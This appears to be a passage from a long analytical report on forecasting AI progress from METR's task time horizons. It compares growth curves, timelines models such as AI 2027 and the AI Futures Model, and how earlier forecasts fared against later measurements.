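Whether an AI that matches people has an infinite horizon also depends on how the horizon is defined. METR uses a fixed success rate, so an agent could equal the best people and still have a finite METR horizon, although its horizon would be infinite if measured relative to human success rates. A comment under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* draws this distinction and argues that the human-relative horizon probably grows hyperbolically, while METR's probably grows exponentially.

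An infinite human-relative horizon wouldn't require a sudden improvement in AI. Suppose someone had measured chess programs by how long a grandmaster needed to think per move to beat them. That time would have become infinite soon after programs overtook grandmasters, even if the programs were improving at their usual pace. The argument also shortens a forecast that uses a one-month threshold only if the curve bends upward before reaching one month.

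In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa accepted that there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, but said there was little data on how strong it would be. He noted that in the AI Futures Project's model, the predicted date when AI fully automates coding can range from 2028 to 2050 depending on this setting alone.

### Rival curves fitted to the same data

In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss tested several shapes on the TH1.1 results. Each shape describes how the models' ability, on a scale like the logarithm of the horizon, changes with release date. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth, a quadratic to superexponential growth and an S-curve to levelling off, while a power law can bend either way. All four fitted the existing data about equally well. Their average forecasts for the 50% horizon, with 95% intervals, were very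 different:

| Ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

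The choice among the three rising curves changes the one-month date by ten months and the 125-year date by more than two and a half years. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. His estimate of that date stayed close to his starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The true uncertainty is larger than the table shows, because he treated the human times as exact.

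Kwa replied that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well. However, his power-law fit favoured growth at least as fast as exponential, which is some evidence against a slowdown having already begun.

Another year of measurements doesn't show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. If horizons had doubled every 4.3 months, Moss's estimate, the longest would have reached 37 hours a year later. If the first doubling had taken 4.3 months and each later one 10% less time than the one before, the longest would have reached 46 hours. METR's figure of about a work week is consistent with both, and its margin of error is far larger than the difference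 between them.

### What could slow the growth

The AI Futures Project lists limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment as reasons the trend could bend downwards. Investment has the clearest ceiling. The group put the leading AI companies' annual revenue at about $20 billion in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, which is most of the world's economic output.

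Revenue growth had been speeding up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts it at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Faster growth pays for more chips in the near term, but it also means the companies reach the ceiling sooner.

Whitfill and colleagues used their equations to forecast horizons under OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, as reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under this forecast, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than under the old trend.

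The delay is longer at 80% because more of the doublings happen after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, each remaining doubling adds seven months to the delay, so a milestone five doublings away arrives almost three years later.

The results for Llama and Qwen also gave weak evidence that extra compute helps less as models grow. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the equations made little difference. Halving compute growth then reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

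The 2033 date now looks too late because it starts from the seven-month trend. The best models had already reached a horizon of about a week by November 2026 and needed only two more doublings to reach a month. At close to the recent pace, they will complete those doublings before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. A compute slowdown matters much more for horizons of several years.

Reinforcement learning could run into a different limit. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can raise that share to 50%, a 50-fold increase, without buying more chips. After that, the share can at most double, so compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training compute. The extra growth that reinforcement learning brought should then fade.

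The gains from such a boost would remain after it ended. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about 11 times longer than two years of doubling every 7. But a forecaster who assumed the 3.5-month doubling time would continue would greatly overestimate later horizons. The 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026 shows no clear sign of such a slowdown.

The forum user dprkay (2026) thinks the share of compute going to reinforcement learning is already very high and may be impossible to double again (*dprkay's Shortform*). dprkay also points to the cost of running AI for researchers. At OpenAI, the heaviest tenth of users were each consuming at least $7,500 worth of model output a day by mid-August 2026, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, spending could double only a few more times before it became unaffordable.

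### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI's own contribution to research could offset these limits. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the most detailed outside attempt to measure that contribution. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent more than eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

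The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this very uncertain. It also thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

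Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up in progress. If so, progress can speed up without the faster compute growth that Whitfill and colleagues' main equations would normally require. They assumed that compute for experiments, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress, and acknowledged that their forecasts would fail once AI labour began to drive that progress.

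The estimate of 1.9 depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The data also fit more than one account of when the change happened. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no change in pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay found that a jump plus a smaller change in slope, to 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the scores well. On that reading, progress was perhaps 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace.

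METR's time horizons don't clearly show the speedup. The horizon rose from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 40 hours over the same year, a doubling every four months, which is no faster than METR's earlier trends for recent models. The two horizons come from different task sets and companies, and either could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Still, if the pace of benchmark progress really doubled and each step on the index corresponds to a fixed number of horizon doublings, the horizon should have grown considerably faster.

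The published evidence can't resolve this because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% estimate therefore rests largely on METR's judgment of material that readers can't examine.

Anthropic's own figures were similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public August report said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on July 15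 had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. If compute and algorithms normally contribute equally, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times. She assumes that experiments and labour matter equally in finding better algorithms, so labour must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because the easiest ideas are found first, she raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelvefold.

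Whether such gains keep compounding depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues include research labour in one version of their equation, where α is the weight on labour relative to experiments. Suppose AI does the research, its labour grows in proportion to *A*, and compute stays fixed. Algorithmic progress then accelerates only if α × λ/β is greater than 1. For OpenAI, they quote estimates of 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, which give a product of 0.64, so progress would gradually slow.

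Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a more favourable estimate, about a 60% chance that software progress would accelerate after AI took over the research. The estimate also accounts for better software making AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous, which raises the return on each improvement.

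## How forecasters turn the trend into a date

To get a date from the trend, a forecaster needs only a doubling time, a starting horizon and a threshold. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a straight line "a great place for a forecast to start". The group has since added dozens of assumptions to that line and now prefers a method that doesn't use time horizons.

### The formula

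If horizons double at a steady rate,

date = start + doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. A work-month of 167 hours is 31 times as long, or 5.0 doublings away. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 375 times as long, or 8.6 doublings away. The table gives the dates for three doubling times: the original seven months, the 4.3 months (131 days) that METR (2026) found on TH1.1 for models since 2023, and the 3.6 months from the longer TH2 tasks.

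| Doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | October 2028 | November 2030 |
| 4.3 months | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 3.6 months | May 2027 | June 2028 |

The doubling time affects the forecast date most, because it multiplies the number of doublings still needed. Shortening it from 7 months to 3.6 brings forward the date of a work-month horizon by 17 months and that of a work-year horizon by 29. Raising the threshold from a work-month to a work-year adds 3.6 doublings, which take 13 to 25 months. The current horizon matters least. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were twice METR's figure, every date would come forward by one doubling time, or 3.6 to 7 months.

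The forecaster also has to choose a success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over an hour, a difference of about 3.4 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, a forecaster who requires 80% success therefore gets a date about 15 months later than one who requires 50%, even with the same threshold and trend.

### The threshold problem

Nobody knows what horizon an agent needs before it can take over a company's coding. Kwa and colleagues used one month, which is a reasonable landmark, but no measurement connects that horizon to the automation of a whole engineering team.

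Even close collaborators disagree widely about how long a task horizon a superhuman coder would need. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) described the model behind AI 2027, a scenario in which a leading company develops a superhuman coder in 2027. Both forecasters used METR's 80% horizons, but Eli Lifland set the threshold at 10 years of work and Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half.

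Lifland first guessed that an agent would need a horizon of about six months on real coding work, as timed by the best engineers. He then multiplied this by twenty because METR's testers are slower and its tasks tidier. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years, a range of nearly 14 doublings. At the 4.5 months per doubling that he and Jurkovic used, the trend would take more than five years to go from the low end to the high end.

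Jurkovic pointed out that METR's human testers would score a horizon of only about 90 minutes, because they failed many of the longer tasks. AI might therefore outperform people at much coding work long before its horizon reached several years. He thought an agent with a one-month horizon could automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues.

A forecaster can also change the threshold without any new measurement of what coding requires. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, lowered his threshold from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings, which brings the date forward by just over six months at his new doubling time of four months.

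In the same update, he cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Getting from an 80% horizon of a little over an hour to a work-year takes about 10.8 doublings, so the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 16 months in a simple extrapolation. His change to the threshold was more arbitrary but had less effect.

Perhaps no finite horizon is enough, because an agent might complete self-contained tasks of any length and still be unable to replace engineers whose work depends on vague aims and other people. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued instead that a superhuman agent needs only a longer horizon than one person could achieve in a lifetime. If a career is 40 years, or 80,000 hours, that is 13.9 doublings from Opus 4.5's horizon. At 4.3 months per doubling, the horizon would reach 80,000 hours in November 2030, less than two years after it reached a work-year.

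A threshold of "one year" means little unless the forecaster also says what kind of year-long task the agent must be able to do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) explains why agents do so well on software tasks with precise instructions and a clear measure of success. They can keep testing and improving their work, so they can usually recover from a bad decision. On many other tasks, poor judgment and unnoticed mistakes hold them back.

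### The AI 2027 timelines model

Lifland and Jurkovic's model, published in April 2025 with help from the forecasting company FutureSearch, predicts when a company will have a superhuman coder. They define this as AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 such agents for every human research engineer on 5% of its computing power. This is much stricter than requiring a long horizon, because METR's measure sets no requirement for speed or computing power.

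The time-horizon method starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. This was a compromise between METR's seven-month trend since 2019, the 3.5-month trend since 2024 and the 2.5-month trend on SWE-bench Verified.

They then divided their probability among three growth curves:

| Growth in the horizon | Lifland | Jurkovic |
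|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45% | 50% |
| Superexponential (each doubling takes 10% less time) | 45% | 40% |
| Subexponential (each doubling takes 10% more time) | 10% | 10% |

After the horizon reaches the threshold, the model adds about four months for the agents to become fast and cheap enough. It subtracts about five weeks because companies have better AI systems internally than the ones METR can test. It also shortens the whole timeline to account for AI speeding up AI research. A computer repeats the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from the forecasters' ranges, which turns their uncertainty into a spread of dates.

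Both forecasters got a median of 2027 from this method, although their thresholds differed by a factor of 83. The superexponential curve is a large part of the explanation. The table applies their central estimates from March 2025, leaving out the adjustments for speed, cost and faster research:

| Threshold | Doublings from 15 minutes | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less |
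|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic: 1.5 months | 9.9 | Late 2028 | Summer 2027 |
| Lifland: 10 years | 16.3 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |

Lifland's higher threshold delays the forecast date by more than two years if the doubling time stays constant. On the superexponential curve the delay is only about eight months, because the extra doublings take little more than a month each on average. Choosing the right threshold is therefore essential for a forecaster who expects exponential growth, but matters little for one who is confident in superexponential growth.

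Lifland put more weight on the document's other method, benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, and adds time for each obstacle between that benchmark and a real job. Lifland allowed three months for handling large codebases and six for working without ready-made feedback, while the FutureSearch forecasters allowed 11 and 18 months.

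With this method, Lifland's median forecast was 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. The method relied on METR's trend more than its name suggests. Lifland's largest gap was the 18 months he estimated it would take for the task horizon to reach about a month, which he calculated by extrapolating METR's doublings.

### The critique and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model, aimed mainly at its superexponential curve. With the model's central estimates, that curve becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever the current horizon. An AI that started with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that started with 15 minutes.

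The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the arithmetic but rejects the example. If doublings get easier as the horizon grows, an AI with a much shorter horizon must be earlier on the curve, where doublings take longer. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, which moves the whole curve later.

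That deals with the nanosecond case, but the forecast still depends heavily on two uncertain numbers, the present doubling time and the rate at which doublings shorten. If the model had used a doubling time of 5.5 months and made each doubling 8% shorter than the last, it would have reached an infinite horizon after 69 months instead of 45. METR's data can't rule out either these values or the ones the model used.

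titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past, and found that it didn't. Much of the mismatch came from a bug in the way the model calculated how much AI speeds up research. The code took a present-day speedup of about 1.1 and a speedup of 8.5 for Lifland's superhuman coder, and let the speedup grow by a constant percentage for each unit of progress between them. Halfway there it had already reached about 3.1. Extended into the past, the same curve fell below 1, as if earlier AI had slowed research down.

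Fixing the bug moved the median by about nine months. The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson, another critic. All the corrections together, including a few the group found itself, moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

With the bug fixed, the superexponential version matched past horizons much better, while the exponential version matched them worse. The group called this luck because it hadn't checked the fit before publication. It also gives little weight to such tests, because METR's early measurements come from very different tasks. The group conceded that its original argument about which curve to use was underdeveloped, but concluded that it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

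titotal and Lifland disagreed more deeply about whether anyone should act on such a model. titotal wanted a strong theoretical justification or a successful test against data before people based life decisions on it, and advised plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people can't avoid the question. Someone deciding whether to go to law school pays most of the cost at the start and gets the benefit over decades, so ignoring AI amounts to assuming it will arrive late.

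Both positions are compatible with using the model as a reason to take 2027 seriously, but the 27-month correction is a good reason not to treat the model's median as precise. The largest change in the first round of revisions, in May 2025, came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research effort, which added 13 months and was unrelated to METR's measurements.

### The AI Futures Model

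In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model. Its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AC milestone drops the old requirement that agents be 30 times faster than the best engineer.

The new model measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The model uses METR's horizons only to set how much effective compute an AC needs.

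Suppose the first doubling of the horizon requires a tenfold increase in effective compute raised to the power τ, and each later doubling requires *d* times the power of the one before. If the threshold is *n* doublings away, the necessary effective compute is

*E*(AC) = *E*(now) × 10^(τ × (1 − *d*^*n*)/(1 − *d*))

When *d* is 1, every doubling is equally hard and the exponent is τ × *n*. The AI Futures Project chose a median of 0.92 for *d*. At that value, twelve doublings need as many powers of ten as 7.9 doublings that are all as hard as the first, and an infinite horizon needs only as many as 12.5 such doublings.

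The *d* value of 0.92 rests partly on Lifland's intuitions about his own programming. He estimated how hard it is to go from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks, from one week to four, and from one year to four. Comparing the hour and week estimates implied a *d* of about 0.93, but comparing the week and year estimates implied about 0.7. He kept a single value near the first because 0.7 fitted the past badly and gave dates that seemed too early compared with other trends.

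A separate part of the model simulates how quickly effective compute grows, taking into account chips, human researchers and AI help for those researchers. The horizon trend can therefore bend even when *d* is 1, which METR's simple extrapolation doesn't allow for.

After the AC, the model tracks research taste instead of the horizon. Research taste is the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. AI reaches the next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), when it matches the best human researcher at this skill. The time between the two milestones depends mainly on how good the AI's research taste is when coding becomes automatic and how fast it improves.

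In August 2026 the group wrote that its method for setting the AC requirement had "huge weaknesses". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave two. It was unclear what horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which led to vastly different predictions. The elaborate simulation still depended on the simple formula's weakest assumptions, because they determined the AC requirement.

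### Coding uplift and revenue as anchors

The group therefore added two other anchors, or measured quantities from which a forecast can start. Its favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that doubles is the uplift minus 1. In the simple version of the method,

date = start + doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

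Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at the AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift minus 1. Growth from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the AC in May 2028.

The threshold is much less of a problem here. Raising the uplift at the AC from 20 to 32, the median in the full AI Futures Model, delays the date by only three and a half months. An AC is by definition an AI that can do all the coding, so its uplift follows more directly from that definition than its time horizon does.

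The difficulty has moved to the other end of the calculation, since nobody has a good measurement of uplift today. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's trial with developers, which found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, and a survey of Anthropic's staff from April 2026, which gave 4. METR thinks that its own figures are too low. Using each figure as the uplift in August 2026, and leaving Kokotajlo's other estimates alone, gives very different dates:

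| Current uplift | Doublings to an uplift of 20 | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (METR's trial, low end) | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 (METR's trial, high end) | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The doubling time is no more certain. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later, which implies a doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months because other researchers he respects thought uplift was growing more slowly.

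The group points out that the doubling time is still right if staff always exaggerate the benefit by the same factor. But the earlier survey's figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the later survey's is a geometric mean. People can also mistake a slowdown for a speedup, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did.

The full model treats uplift in more detail. It assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-curve with a ceiling slightly above 100%, so that AI eventually does all of them. As the share nears 100%, uplift grows faster than exponentially. The forecaster supplies today's uplift and its doubling time, and the model calculates the capability level at which AI can do all the tasks.

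The revenue anchor relates the leading AI developer's revenue to its best model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to the AI Futures Project, annualised revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the leading score was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecaster guesses how much a company will earn when it first reaches the AC, then finds the matching ECI score. The group used a median of five- to sevenfold a year for present revenue growth because it expected the recent tenfold growth to slow.

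Revenue is easy to measure, but it tracks coding ability only indirectly, because companies can also earn more by using a larger share of their chips to serve customers or by charging more for the same model. The revenue level that corresponds to an AC is also a guess. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a tenfold error in that level moves the date by about 15 months.

All three anchors gave similar dates for the AC, which the forecasters found surprising and somewhat encouraging. The agreement made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce.

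This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. The same people chose the inputs for each anchor, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift inputs. Each anchor determines how capable an AC must be, but all three rely on the same assumptions about chips, researchers and automation to estimate when AI will reach that level. An error in those assumptions would move all three dates together.

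The forecasters gave most weight to uplift, combined the three results, and then adjusted them by judgment. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030, which he thought too confident and lowered to 60%. The final medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, a spread of more than two years among three people using one model. All three forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

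### METR's simpler model

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa, one of the horizon paper's main authors, published a forecast that does not use horizons, in a METR research note titled *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. His model has 8 parameters, and METR describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which had 33.

Kwa left out the time horizon because the AI Futures Model's dates depend heavily on its setting for superexponential growth. He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine that setting, and that rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range much more.

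His model predicts *f*, the fraction of AI research and development work that AI can do. It has two equations:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

*f* = σ(*v* × (ln(*C* × *S*) − ln *E*))

In the first equation, *S* is the efficiency of the software, *L* is the number of human researchers and *C* is compute. People work only on tasks that AI can't do, so when AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and when it can do 99%, each gets a hundred times as many. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

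The second equation uses an S-curve, σ, to convert effective compute (*C* × *S*) into the fraction of tasks AI can do. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of them, and *v* sets how steeply the fraction rises. Kwa's range for 1/*v* is 1.5 to 4.2, so going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

A rough calculation with his central values comes close to the full result. Suppose AI could do 37.5% of the work in January 2026, and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, 5-fold from software and 2.6-fold from chips. The log-odds of automation must rise by 5.1 to reach 99%. They rise by 0.9 a year (ln 13 divided by 2.85), so AI reaches 99% in the autumn of 2031. The model's median is about a year later, partly because it assumes that compute and the number of researchers grow more slowly after 2029.

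METR presents several of the assumptions as deliberately conservative, such as that AI never does all of the work and that finishing more of some tasks can't make up for finishing too few of others. Research output still rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035 in most of Kwa's simulations. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people choose to slow it down.

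The date is most sensitive to β and *v*, and Kwa had to guess both. He found that only high values of both β and 1/*v* would push 99% automation beyond 2036. The growth of software efficiency is also uncertain, since Whitfill and colleagues' interval for past progress goes as low as 2-fold a year. Using 2-fold instead of 5-fold in the rough calculation gives late 2034, without accounting for any slowdown in compute.

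Kwa's model avoids the threshold problem by forecasting automation directly, but it isn't fully independent of forecasts that use the trend. He wrote it in about 15 hours and took his parameter values from other timelines models and from asking around. He also suggests that researchers could estimate *v* from time horizons, perhaps with a correction for the difference between benchmarks and real work. He wanted to test the model on earlier years, but AI did so little of the research before 2025 that there is hardly any data to test it against.

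## How forecasts built on the trend have fared

By late 2026 METR had measured enough new models to check the shorter-range forecasts. Most extrapolations of the time horizon were too low, and the original seven-month trend was too low by a factor of six. Nobody can yet check the forecasts of automated coding or automated research in the same way, because neither has happened and most of the predicted dates are still ahead.

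### The two trend lines from 2025

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated a long-run doubling time of seven months. They also estimated a doubling time of 143 days from the 2024 models alone, but did not trust it much. The table extrapolates both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon in February 2025 and compares the results with METR's later 50% horizons.

| Date and model | Seven-month line | 143-day line | METR's measurement |
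|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, GPT-5 | 1 h 25 min | 1 h 50 min | 2 h 17 min (TH1) |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 h | 3 h 10 min | 4 h 49 min (TH1) |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 h 35 min | 4 h 30 min | About 12 h (TH1.1) |
| November 2026, best models | 6 h 35 min | 18 h | About 40 h (TH2) |

Every measurement is above both lines. For GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 this is only weak evidence against the predictions, because METR's 95% intervals included both. The interval for Opus 4.6, which starts at 5.3 hours, excludes both predictions, though it only narrowly excludes the faster line's. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens METR's intervals by 14%, which would make that margin even smaller.

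The seven-month line would reach 40 hours in May 2028, a year and a half after METR reported that horizon. The 143-day line would reach it in May 2027, about six months late. A forecaster who had used the faster rate in early 2025, against the paper's advice, would have done much better.

Some of the gap may come from the measurements. The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate the March 2026 correction, which METR says shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR also changed its task set twice over the period, and the longest tasks rely heavily on estimates of how long humans take. If those estimates are twice as long as they should be, the best models' horizon in November would have been 20 hours, close to the 18 hours on the faster line but still three times the figure on the seven-month line.

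Kwa and colleagues forecast that the horizon would reach one month between late 2028 and early 2031. This forecast is also likely to be too late, since at the most recent growth rate the horizon would reach one month in summer 2027.

### Greenblatt's and Cotra's forecasts

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research thought very fast progress was plausible, perhaps with an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lengthened his timelines. He estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days so far in 2025, but thought this might reflect a single jump when o3 was released, with progress since then closer to the historical rate. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years, which would give a two-week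 horizon around the start of 2028.

A 170-day doubling time, starting from GPT-5's time horizon, gives a horizon of about 15 hours for November 2026, and continuing the 135-day rate gives about 25 hours. Both are below METR's figure of 40 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach two working weeks (80 hours) in March 2027, about ten months before Greenblatt expected. The 8-hour horizon he had considered possible by August 2025 arrived within about six months of that date.

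Greenblatt also cut his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, from 25% to 15%. For the start of 2033 he cut it only from 50% to 45%, because steady progress on METR's tasks made him more confident that fast growth would last. He made the larger cut mainly because he saw only a 25% chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028. His median estimate was that research engineering would be automated around two years after AI reached that horizon.

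Greenblatt's forecast for the 80% horizon has not yet been resolved. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over an hour in February 2026. To reach a month by the start of 2028, the 80% horizon would have to double about every 97 days from that point. If it doubles every 3.6 months, like the 50% horizon, it will reach a month in spring 2028. Greenblatt may be right about the date, but the margin will be much smaller than his 25% estimate implied.

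A commenter asked Greenblatt whether he was inferring too much from one model, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. Later results support the objection, at least for the time horizon.

Ajeya Cotra made her forecast on January 14, 2026, when Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. On March 5 she wrote that the forecast already looked much too conservative.

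Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours was only part of her reason, since she thought the figure was noisy. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its set would take people more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once, though only four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler to precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months.

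METR's November figure of 40 hours equals the 80th percentile of her January forecast. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be around 52 hours at the end of December, about twice her January median and half her March guess. On that projection, her March revision was too high by about the same factor as her January median was too low. Greenblatt revised his forecast downward after GPT-5, which also moved it further from the later measurements. In both cases, one new model prompted a large change in the forecast.

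Besides the new data point, Cotra argued for faster growth on the grounds that a month-long software project is usually easier to divide into parts than an hour of debugging. An agent that could do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by giving the parts to other agents. One of her colleagues at METR had proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team needs, instead of one person. On that view, the usual measure should have started to grow superexponentially in early 2026. The November results show fast growth but no clear shift to superexponential growth. However, they barely test the argument, because the best models had not yet reached 80 hours.

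These checks cover less than two years and fewer than six doublings, on tasks that a program can usually grade. They support using a recent doubling time for forecasts a year or so ahead. They provide much less evidence about research that depends on judgment, at which models remain weaker.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 made dated predictions about many things besides the time horizon, including benchmark scores, company revenue, computing power and how much AI speeds up research. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared these predictions with what had happened by the end of 2025. They gave each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, which is 1 if progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if it was half as fast. They then combined the multipliers.

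Their main result was that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The figure depends on the averaging method. Combining the predictions by category, which they preferred, gave between 58% and 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The individual results varied widely:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
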